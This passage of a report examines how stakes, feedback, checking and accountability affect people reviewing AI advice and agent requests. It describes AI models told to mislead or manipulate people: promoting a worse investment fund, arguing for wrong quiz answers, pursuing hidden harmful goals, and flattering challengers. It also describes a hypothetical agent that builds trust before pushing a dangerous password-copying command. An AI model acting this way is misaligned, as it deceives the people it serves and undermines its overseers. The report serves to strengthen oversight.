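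Higher stakes also didn't remove the extra confidence that comes with AI. Both groups together rated their confidence at 82 out of 100 on puzzles with AI available and 78 on the one they solved alone, and they were just as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Still, an answer rated ten points higher had 22% better odds of being right, which gives people some basis for deciding when to overrule an AI, though not a strong one.

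Shaw and Nave's second study tested the effect of a time limit, with 485 people. When the AI was wrong, people who consulted it followed its answer 72% of the time with 30 seconds per puzzle and 75% of the time with no limit. The deadline made people worse at the puzzles but no more likely to follow bad advice. Trust in AI mattered far more. People who trusted AI more were more likely to open the chat and follow its advice, with or without a deadline, while scores on a short intelligence test predicted neither. An employer might therefore gain more from choosing sceptical reviewers than from paying trusting ones a larger bonus, although this is a correlation and sceptics may also reject good advice.

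### Where higher stakes increased reliance

When an algorithm is clearly better than the people it advises, paying those people for accuracy can make them follow it more. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, had almost 1,500 people estimate the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Some worked alone, while others made an estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the algorithm's estimate, from 0% for ignoring it to 100% for adopting it. People paid for accuracy moved nearly 10 percentage points further than people on a fixed fee, and people competing for a prize moved about 6 points further.

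The example of the 60% person and the 80% adviser predicts this result. The algorithm was so much better at predicting prices that the best combination of the two estimates would have given the participant's own almost no weight. But Marcoccia and colleagues cite research showing that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, so participants on a fixed fee had plenty of room to rely on the algorithm more.

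Paying people for accuracy had a shorter-lived effect on their effort. Those paid spent about 15 seconds longer than others on the first apartment but only about three seconds longer on each of the last five. They continued to rely more on the algorithm than others did until the end. A reviewer given a new bonus might similarly study each request at first but later mostly defer to the monitor.

It is less certain that the incentives improved the estimates. An abstract for a seminar on the same research, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, reported that they did, but most of the differences in the final analysis are too small to distinguish from chance. The same abstract notes that older studies found the opposite effect on reliance, with incentives leading people to neglect useful algorithms. One of these was the experiment in which people who were paid for right answers abandoned a good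 formula for predicting honours students. Higher pay makes people want the best method, but they may still think their own judgment is better than the algorithm.

The effect of stakes also depended on the details in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Crowdworkers judged whether a review was genuine, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. In some conditions, each mistake reduced their bonus. In the initial results, people facing large penalties accepted more correct advice and rejected more wrong advice than people with a guaranteed bonus, but the same people were more inclined to follow wrong advice when the penalties were small. In a follow-up with 76 people, software highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's verdict. This time, people who could lose money rejected less of the wrong advice than those with a guaranteed bonus, although the difference was significant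 only when the penalties were small.

The researchers later revised the design and got more discouraging results. Everyone now worked under three conditions: ordinary pay, deductions for mistakes, and a time limit. One group also read a short explanation in which ChatGPT argued for whichever verdict the AI had given, genuine or fake, on the review. Taken together, the deductions and the time limit made people about 15% less likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it, and the explanations made them about 21% less likely. The effect of the deductions was clearest among people who read ChatGPT's explanations.

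The two versions do not directly contradict each other, because the first compared different people under different pay schemes, while the second compared the same people across conditions and added a more persuasive kind of explanation. In both, people did little better than chance on their own. The AI in the first version was right 86% of the time, though participants did not know this. Participants who suspected they were bad at spotting fakes had good reason to rely on the AI, and more reason when mistakes cost them money.

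### Longer deliberation and more mistakes

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) also found more overreliance at higher stakes, but in a task where following the AI was a poor way to earn the bonus. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of virtual creatures made of blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of several symptoms. Each person judged 40 pictures alone, then again with an AI's diagnosis, which was right for 28 and wrong for 12.

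The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild. They could earn a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75% and disappear at 60%. The raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and saw a warning on the screen. Their bonus was £4.50, but it would start to shrink below 90% and disappear at 75%. Higher stakes thus meant more money, a harder target and graver consequences all at once. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

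After exclusions, 52 people remained. When working with the AI, the raised-stakes group took longer over each picture than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate. It also made more errors on the pictures the AI got wrong. Johnson also looked at cases where a person had been right alone and the AI then contradicted them. The typical person kept the right answer in 42% of these cases at low stakes and 33% at raised stakes, a difference just short of statistical significance.

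Wanting the bonus doesn't easily explain this, because always following the AI would have produced 70% right answers, enough to earn about £1 at low stakes but nothing at raised stakes. Participants had some chance to realise this, because they had practised on 20 pictures with the right answers shown, and the AI had been wrong on six. But the AI's first six diagnoses in the main task were correct, which may have restored some of their trust. Johnson suggests that the pictures left people unsure of their own judgement, and that they went along with the AI under pressure, perhaps because this let them feel less responsible for the result.

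The bonus at raised stakes may have given people less reason to work on each picture than its size implies, because the first 30 right answers earned nothing. Someone who expected to get about 28 right would have gained nothing by getting one more. If the bonus then rose evenly, each right answer between the 30th and the 36th was worth 75 pence, compared with 25 pence between the 24th and the 30th at low stakes.

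In Johnson's experiment, taking longer to decide was associated with better resistance to wrong AI advice at low stakes, but not apparently at raised stakes. At low stakes, people who took one standard deviation longer had about three times the odds (3.09) of keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. Raised stakes multiplied that ratio by 0.32, bringing it to about 1. Johnson reports that people at raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, which is a stronger claim than these estimates support. People with more to lose may have spent the extra time worrying or looking for reasons to agree with the AI, but the experiment didn't record what they were thinking.

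This is a small study, and its stakes may not have felt very different to the two groups, since the median rating of the task's importance was five out of five in both. Even so, its results are a reason not to treat longer deliberation as proof of better oversight. If a company introduced a penalty and its reviewers then spent twice as long on each request, it could easily conclude that the penalty was working.

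### Checking, feedback and the form of pay

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from whether people could check the advice. People could test the answer to a puzzle, and those with pay and feedback rejected more of the wrong answers. They had no good way to check the price of an apartment or the honesty of a hotel review, and on those tasks higher stakes mostly increased reliance on the AI. The film questions fall in between, because people who had seen a film might remember enough to doubt the AI's answer.

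Johnson's experiment fits less well, because higher stakes made participants rely more on wrong advice even though they could look for the symptoms themselves and download a guide to them. Checking only helps people who trust the result, and these participants may not have trusted theirs. The creatures in the main task stood in more varied positions than those in the practice pictures, which may have made the symptoms harder to judge.

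Money reduced reliance on wrong answers about films even without feedback, so feedback can't be essential for stakes to have this effect. Feedback may matter more when an AI is usually right, because people then need to see its record to know how far to trust it. Of the experiments here that reduced reliance on wrong advice, only Shaw and Nave's gave people feedback as they went along, and its AI was right often enough to be worth consulting.

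Paying for each decision doesn't guarantee resistance either. In the film-question and puzzle experiments, people were paid for each answer and relied less on wrong advice when the stakes were higher. Johnson's bonus depended on the whole task and had the opposite effect. But the hotel-review experiment also deducted money for each mistake, and in its revised version this mostly made people worse at resisting the AI. Because the experiments differ in several ways, they can't show how the form of payment alone affects reliance on wrong advice.

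Reviewers of AI actions will often have a more reliable adviser than any of these participants did, which makes checking harder to justify. Suppose one in every 1,000 requests that a monitor marks as safe is dangerous, and a one-minute check would catch half of the dangerous ones. If a reviewer values that minute at $1, the check is worth doing only if an unsafe approval would cost them more than $2,000. If the penalty is smaller, their best policy is to follow the monitor every time, even though this means approving the dangerous requests it marks as safe.

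## Whether people with money at stake resist an AI that argues for the wrong choice

An AI agent seeking approval can argue its case, whereas a monitor only marks a request as safe. Several research groups have had AI models argue for wrong or harmful choices to people who stood to earn more by choosing well.

None of these experiments randomly varied how much the listener could gain or lose, so they show that people can still be persuaded when they have something at stake, but not what larger stakes would do. Marcoccia and colleagues did compare people with and without money at stake in their studies of film questions, but their AI gave wrong answers without being told to steer people. The pay of human persuaders has varied more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), some competed for a £10 bonus and others for prizes of up to £1,000. But in that paper's first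 study, the people they talked to gave opinions on British policies, so there were no right answers to pay them for.

### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran an online experiment in which one choice was always worse. Investors received 100 units in each of six periods and decided how much to put into an index fund before they saw the fees of two providers, whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3%.

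An investor can find the better fund with two multiplications. For someone investing 100 units per period, the first fund leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91, or 89.2 units, and the second leaves (100 − 6) × 0.97, or 91.2. The market then multiplies both figures by the same amount, so the second fund is better however the market performs. For someone investing 45 units, the first fund is better because it leaves 39.1 units, compared with 37.8 for the second.

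Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. Others first had to exchange messages with a chatbot that the researchers had told to promote a randomly chosen fund. The chatbot could give good advice, since the same model picked the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to. Another group talked to human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting.

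| Adviser | Investors choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Investors choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the investor's bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Paid human adviser | 80% | 49% |

The neutral chatbot cut the share of good choices by 29.3 percentage points when it promoted the worse fund. Human advisers reduced it by about half as much. Professional financial advisers reduced it more than ordinary participants did, but less than the chatbot.

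Knowing about the bank's interest gave investors no measurable protection. They knew that another participant represented the bank and would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but not which fund would earn that person the bonus. More specific warnings may not help much either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of people shopping for a book with a persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored one. When sponsored books were labelled and people were told in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

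The fund chatbot seems to have made investors more willing to accept whichever fund it promoted, without making them worse at telling the funds apart. They chose the promoted fund 87% of the time when it was the better one and 66% of the time when it was the worse one, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7. Investors without advice were right 64% of the time, which also gives a d′ of about 0.7. For reviewers, this would correspond to a lower approval threshold with unchanged sensitivity. A penalty that makes reviewers stricter could in principle cancel such a change, but they would need to know how strongly the AI was influencing them to know how much stricter to be.

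Greubel and colleagues tried to find out why the chatbot was more effective than people. The chatbot and the people used similar arguments and sent a similar number of messages, though the chatbot's messages tended to be longer. The chatbot's conversations scored higher for persuasiveness, which accounted for much of the difference in effectiveness. But the scores came from GPT-5 mini, which had also written the chatbot's advice and may have scored its own style higher.

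### What the investors could lose

Participants earned £4.46 on average, including a fixed fee of £2.50. Under the payment rule, an investor who put everything into the fund could expect to make about £2.54 from the better provider and £2.48 from the worse one, so a wrong choice cost about 6p. For other amounts invested, the expected loss was at most about 9p. The human advisers had far more at stake than the investors, because £2.50 of their pay depended on the same decision.

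At these stakes, checking was hardly worthwhile. Investors with the neutral chatbot chose the better fund 61% of the time, averaged over good and bad advice. A check that always found the right answer would therefore have been worth about 2p to someone who had invested everything. If that person valued their time at £9 an hour, the check would have been worth about nine seconds of it. With stakes a hundred times larger, it would have been worth about a quarter of an hour, which is plenty of time for two multiplications. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a reviewer who could lose a month's pay would be as easy to mislead on a question they could check.

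Persuasion had an effect of similar size in an experiment with nothing at stake. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, people who talked to an AI with a hidden harmful goal moved towards a harmful option in about 60% of cases. With a neutral AI, they did so in 28% of cases according to the paper's main text and 36% according to its abstract, so the hidden goal added between 26 and 33 percentage points. The tasks differ too much from the fund experiment for a close comparison, but the risk of losing 6p may not have felt very different from no risk.

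### Spending a bonus and splitting a prize

People may say an AI has convinced them and still keep their money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) looked at both beliefs and spending in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants talked to a Google model with a covert goal or read cards slanted toward the same goal. The subject was a public policy, an investment or a food supplement.

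Participants then had what they believed was a chance to back their decision with real money. In the American version of the policy task, they could give some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the investment task, they could risk an extra $1 on the plan they had just made. In the health task, they could give up some or all of their bonus for a trial of the supplement they preferred.

The AI changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did on policy and investment, with mixed results on health, but it made them more likely to commit money only in the investment task. This doesn't show that real stakes protect people, because the campaign group always shared the participant's final opinion, whichever side the AI had taken. Someone could therefore reject the AI's argument and donate, or accept it and prefer to keep the $3. None of the tasks had a plainly wrong choice, either.

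The bonuses and results both differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. But the countries differ in too many other ways for this to show that the size of the bonus had an effect.

The same studies suggest that reviewers shouldn't expect manipulation to be obvious. When Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its responses in the policy task contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the covert goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective in that task. Sabour and colleagues likewise found that an AI with a hidden goal did not lead more people to harmful choices when it was also given a set of psychological tactics.

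*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with an AI had no clear effect on a decision about real money. Participants had a chance to win £97 in a lottery and were asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, but average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no conversation. The differences were not statistically significant.

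This is weak evidence that people resist persuasion when money is at stake, because the AI wasn't trying to persuade them. It was given a description of the decision and instructions to stay on topic. In 87% of conversations it endorsed what the person was already planning, and it never openly challenged them. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The decision also had no right answer, so whether people changed their plans doesn't show whether they judged well. The experiment could also have missed a real effect, since its figures are compatible with the AI having reduced donations by as much as £10.

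### Paid quiz takers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their chat partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

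Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a human did. They chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85% of the time when a human did. Some would have given those answers anyway, so the figures overstate how many people changed their minds. But Claude's deceptive arguments cost people money by making them less accurate than those who took the quiz alone.

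Most quiz takers therefore rejected the wrong answers, whereas about two-thirds of investors accepted the worse fund. This may be because many quiz takers already knew some of the answers, while few people have an opinion about two invented funds.

Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues think people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. Claude had argued for wrong answers about half the time, so people had many chances to see this. Liu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3 and found that persuasiveness varied between AI models.

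Having a reason to be wary of an AI may not protect people who can't tell when to be wary. The UK AI Security Institute studied 16,000 people playing deception games that gave them an incentive to withhold information from AI partners. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen) reports that AI systems were better than humans at getting secrets out of the players. Some players may have given information away because they thought they were talking to a person, in which case a larger reward for keeping quiet would have done little to stop them.

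### Learning an AI's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. They could change their answer after each discussion.

In the third of four experiments, the AI argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four discussions. In the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had been most confidently right about. Participants' average confidence on that question was 95%. Half of the participants learned the right answer after every question, and half never did. For comparison, some participants saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer, without reasons or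 a chance to reply.

The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

| AI's earlier record | Feedback | After a conversation | After a one-line hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |

With feedback, 21% of people followed an AI that had been wrong every time. Without it, 48% did, and the AI's record made no significant difference. People were easier to mislead when they had little confidence in their own answers. In the first two experiments, which used questions of this kind, an AI that had been wrong four times persuaded 61% of people who had feedback and 89% of those who didn't, though its final answer was right in some of these cases.

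The participants in these three experiments were psychology students, and Jones and colleagues report no bonus for right answers. Feedback therefore more than halved the AI's success in the third experiment without any increase in stakes. We can't tell from this experiment whether a large bonus would have had as large an effect, but simple arithmetic suggests why a bonus alone might not.

Suppose a reviewer thinks an adviser has a 90% chance of being good, meaning right nine times in ten, and a 10% chance of being bad, meaning right one time in ten. A bad adviser is nine times as likely to make an error, so finding one error lowers the odds that the adviser is good from nine to one to even, and finding a second lowers them to one to nine. A reviewer who never learns of the errors still expects the adviser to be right 82% of the time. A larger penalty for mistakes doesn't change that estimate,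 and may only give the reviewer more reason to rely on the adviser.

Reviewers of AI actions often get no feedback on whether their decisions were right. An approved script may copy passwords to an outside server without anyone noticing, and nobody finds out whether a refused request was safe, because it never runs. Mixing in test requests with known answers would provide some of this feedback.

Feedback can also make people easier to deceive. When the AI had been right four times and people knew it, 67% let it talk them out of an answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those without feedback. Each group had only about 50 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Reviewers face a similar danger, because an agent might make hundreds of safe requests and then argue for one dangerous command. Although feedback would help expose an agent that is often wrong, it would make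 reviewers trust this one more.

Even people who knew an AI was unreliable couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, people who got feedback on an AI that was always wrong rated the likelihood that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that it had been instructed to mislead them at 5.9. This matters because asking an agent to explain itself is a reasonable next step for a reviewer if the agent has made a mistake, but much less useful if it is trying to mislead.

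### Asking the persuader

A reviewer with a lot to lose will probably ask more questions, and the agent that made the request is the easiest one to ask. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Kellogg, Randazzo and colleagues studied what can happen when people question an AI about its suggestions. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. They tried to check its suggestions by asking GPT-4 to justify them, pointing out inconsistencies and pushing back.

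GPT-4 defended its original answer more strongly after these challenges. It first gave more statistics and information to support its recommendation. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but did not change its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it appealed in a wider range of ways to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with them. Randazzo thinks this can persuade people or wear them down until they accept the output.

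The study shows how one model responded to challenges, but it is much weaker evidence that challenging an AI leads people to worse decisions. Stephen Downes points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it didn't, some of the model's persistence may have been reasonable. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study included 244 consultants. If the 72 were those who chose to challenge the model, they may have differed from the rest in skill or in the quality of the answers they received.

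Jones and colleagues did not find that longer conversations were more persuasive. In their second experiment, each extra message was associated with a slightly lower chance that the AI would succeed, and in the third there was no clear relationship. In that third experiment, however, AI conversations changed 42% of people's final answers, compared with 17% for one-line hints.

Talking to the AI also helped people tell its true claims from its false ones. In the earlier discussions of that experiment, people without feedback who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. With one-line hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Conversation raised d′ from around zero to about 0.9, but it also led people to accept wrong answers more often. Questioning an agent could likewise lead a reviewer to reject fewer safe actions but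 approve more unsafe ones.

An answer should reassure a reviewer only if a dishonest agent would have answered differently. If a reviewer asks whether a script sends data anywhere, a deceptive agent with a dangerous script will say no, just as an honest agent with a safe one would. The reviewer learns nothing from that answer, however detailed and confident it is. A larger penalty for a wrong approval might make the reviewer ask five such questions instead of one and feel more certain after each reply.

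Questions are more useful when they lead to something the reviewer can check independently. Walsh's article advises people to verify facts outside the chat, and Sinan Can Demir similarly took his doubts about the malicious code to a different AI model. A reviewer can also ask the agent which line of the script sets where its output goes, then read that line or run the script in a sealed copy of the system.

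## What having to answer for a decision does to judgement

Checking a script takes time, and often nobody else knows whether the reviewer did it. Employers can encourage checking by making reviewers explain their decisions to someone. This puts the reviewer's reputation at stake, because a manager, a client or the public could lose respect for them if they explain a decision poorly. Psychologists call this accountability, meaning the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others.

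Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran many of the early experiments, told Beck in an interview for *The Atlantic* that accountability almost always influences decisions but doesn't always improve them. He said much depends on who answers to whom, for what, and under what ground rules.

### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically mainly when they learn about it before they decide and don't know what their audience wants to hear. The effect also depends on people believing that the audience cares about accuracy, will ask how they reached their decision and has a legitimate reason to ask.

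In one of Tetlock's experiments, people read evidence about a defendant and tended to judge him more harshly if the incriminating evidence came first. This effect disappeared in people who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict, but not in people who learned this only after reading the evidence. A team that wants to release a model often presents its case before anyone presents the risks, so a reviewer who knows beforehand that they will have to explain the decision may be less swayed by hearing that case first.

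People who know what their audience thinks can simply agree with it. Tetlock assumed that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to, according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his 1985 essay. Professionals may do this too. In a simulated meeting about advertisements, described in *Do the Right Thing*, accountability didn't always make staff from several advertising agencies emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise whatever the people they answered to would accept. Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that people outside the laboratory usually know their audience. A reviewer at an AI company will often know whether their manager wants a release to go ahead.

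When people make a decision and only then learn that they will have to justify it, they tend to defend it. Suppose a reviewer has approved six versions of a model and then hears that a committee will examine those approvals. Refusing the seventh version on similar evidence would suggest that the earlier approvals were mistakes, so the reviewer has a reason to find the evidence reassuring.

A reviewer who expects criticism whatever they decide may hedge, for example by asking for another meeting or approving with vague conditions. Accountability can also make people give too much weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because they want to seem thorough. This could help a persuader who pads a weak case with pages of harmless facts. People who think an audience has no right to question them may resent having to explain themselves and give it little thought. An engineer who believes that a form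 exists only to give the company someone to blame may write whatever gets it accepted.

### Automated aids that are sometimes wrong

Researchers have also tested whether accountability makes people check what a machine tells them. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues had students do a simulated flight task, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. Some students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

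Skitka reports in *Automation* how often people made mistakes on this task without added accountability. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and only one student followed none. The aid still raised the overall rate of correct responses from about 84% to 89%, so it made sense to use it, and the students' mistake was not looking at the gauges.

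Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then added accountability to a task of this kind in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong recommendations. Having to answer for response speed or for keeping the symbol on target did not have this benefit. Holding a company's reviewers accountable for how quickly they clear requests therefore probably doesn't lead them to check more.

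Professional pilots responded less to imposed accountability. In a flight-simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on pilots' performance, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for their flying. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This correlation was found after the experiment, and it may mean only that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

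Two smaller experiments are more encouraging. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a target search in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure in the room. Those who expected an interview afterwards differed significantly from the rest in how many resources they shared, and their scores also differed. But the researchers told the others that nobody was collecting data, so the difference may partly reflect whether people thought the game mattered.

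There is little comparable evidence from current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that overreliance on automation appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* is an experiment that varies whether people who use an AI to forecast product demand are accountable for its errors. It began in October 2025 and is due to run until December 2027.

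### Writing down reasons for accepting AI advice

The closest recent experiment tested one part of accountability, having to give reasons. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students on a data science course wrote a short research proposal and then saw eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or an illogical interpretation of possible results. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, but only a randomly chosen half had to write a brief reason each time.

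| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions than the others and at least as many sound ones. They were better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, not just stricter. If accepting a flawed suggestion counts as an unsafe approval, their d′, a measure of this ability, was about 1.3, compared with 0.5 for the others.

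The students did the exercise anonymously, so fear for their reputations probably contributed little to the gain. Writing a reason may have helped by making them stop and look at each suggestion. If so, an employer could get some of the benefit of accountability without putting anyone's reputation at risk.

Many of the written reasons were poor, though. Students most often justified accepting a flawed suggestion with vague praise, such as "it's reasonable". Others cited a general rule, such as that extra evidence is always good, without asking whether this evidence was real. Some repeated the benefits the AI had promised, especially when it recommended an unsuitable structure for the proposal. A reviewer could likewise copy an agent's argument into an approval form, and a more persuasive agent would make the form look better.

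It may also matter that Tao and colleagues required reasons for acceptances as well as rejections. In code review, usually only a request for changes needs explaining, which makes approving easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Requiring reasons only for refusals could therefore lead to more unsafe approvals.

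### Accountable people and statements marked as false

Accountability can fail even when people know which information to distrust. Before their experiments with bonuses, Pantazi and colleagues (2020) tested accountability using the same kind of robbery reports, in which one speaker read true statements and the other read false ones. They told some students at the start that they would have to justify their judgements to the experimenter on video. Others learned this after hearing the reports, and a third group was never told.

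On average, the 71 students judged a robber 0.94 points more harshly on ten-point scales when the false statements made him look worse. Accountability did not measurably reduce this effect, whether students learned of it early or late. Those who learned early also remembered the reports less accurately. They mistook more true statements for false ones and were worse than the students with no accountability at telling the two apart. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that the extra effort may have backfired by making the false statements come to mind more easily.

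Each group had only 23 or 24 students, so a modest benefit remains possible. Still, the result contrasts with the later experiments, in which a bonus for a fair sentence reduced the influence of the false statements if people knew about the bonus beforehand. Perhaps the bonus gave people a clear goal, while the video interview mainly gave them something to prepare for. A student can prepare a fluent justification for a harsh sentence without noticing that it depends on a false detail.

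Pantazi and colleagues also tested 42 professional judges with an average of nearly ten years' experience. The false statements influenced the judges about as much as they had influenced the students, and more experienced judges did no better. Judges proposed an average of 2.3 years in prison when false statements made the crime look worse and 1.2 years when they made it look milder. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 13 proposed terms as outliers, all for the milder version. In the memory test, judges remembered 25% of the false statements as true but only 5% of the true ones as false. Judges are used to explaining their decisions and knowing that a higher court may overturn them, but neither this nor their experience seems to have protected them from the false statements.

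### Answering for results or for reasoning

A manager can hold a reviewer accountable for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how the reviewer reached it (process accountability). Process accountability worked better in early experiments. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people made better probability judgements when they expected to explain their procedure than when they expected to be judged only on their results. Having to explain a procedure gives people a reason to consider all the available evidence, while expecting to be judged on results adds pressure without showing them how to do better.

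In a much longer experiment, Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for outcomes (the accuracy of their forecasts), for their reasoning, for both or for neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, those who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge that was more useful to other forecasters. Answering for both combined some of the advantages of each.

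The length of the tournament may explain much of the disagreement. Forecasters who answer for results over ten months can learn from their mistakes and drop methods that don't work, even if the rules recommend them. In a single laboratory session, people have little chance to do this.

Reviewers of AI actions are often closer to the laboratory case, because unsafe requests are rare and results are a poor measure of who is careful. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer handles 200. A reviewer who approves them all unread has an 82% chance of never approving a dangerous one, compared with 90% for a reviewer who catches half of the dangerous requests. A manager judging the two on results would usually see no dangerous approvals from either, and might promote the careless reviewer for working faster.

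Process accountability lets the manager see the difference if they look at what each reviewer checked. But people may go through the steps without doing the checking. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, some students wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion. That happened to be the right decision each time, but it doesn't show that they had found the flaws. A reviewer could just as easily tick "I have read the script" without reading it. Outcome accountability is harder to satisfy with words, because good paperwork doesn't restore a deleted database.

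In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people who set rules for an AI agent in advance, because they can't review its every action, should have to explain harm it causes even if they did nothing wrong. Their reason is that these people had an earlier chance to take precautions. This is a moral argument about who owes an explanation, and it leaves open whether owing one would lead people to take better precautions.

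### Auditors who find nothing wrong

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate, and the profession expects them to be sceptical. They also face persuasion from the client's managers, who can usually offer an innocent explanation when a figure looks odd. The auditor can accept the explanation or investigate further, which takes time and may annoy the client.

In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Brazel, Jackson and colleagues found that supervisors gave auditors lower ratings when their justified scepticism uncovered no misstatement (a material error in the accounts) than when it did, even though the auditors couldn't have known in advance what they would find. If something suspicious usually has an innocent explanation, an auditor who investigates whenever there is good reason to will mostly find nothing, and may conclude that accepting the next explanation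 is safer for their career.

This habit seems hard to correct. Brazel and other colleagues reproduced the result in a 2019 follow-up and tried to prevent it, without success. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism? It Depends* (2022), Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested whether rewards could help and found that the answer depends on the circumstances. So an audit firm can't assume that a bonus for scepticism will undo what people have learned from their supervisors' ratings.

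Reviewers who refuse safe requests could easily face the same treatment. In the worked example, when one request in 100 is unsafe, a reviewer following the best possible rule at the lower penalty refuses about 38 unsafe requests and nearly 350 safe ones out of 10,000. About nine in ten refusals turn out to be unnecessary, even though the reviewer has done nothing wrong. A supervisor who gives credit only for refusals that stopped something dangerous would mark the reviewer down for the unnecessary ones.

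Reviewers may get even less credit than auditors, because an auditor can point to a misstatement, while a script that a reviewer refuses never runs and so causes no harm that would prove the reviewer right. Unless someone investigates, the team that wrote the script may still believe it was safe and see the refusal only as a delay.

### Who the reviewer answers to

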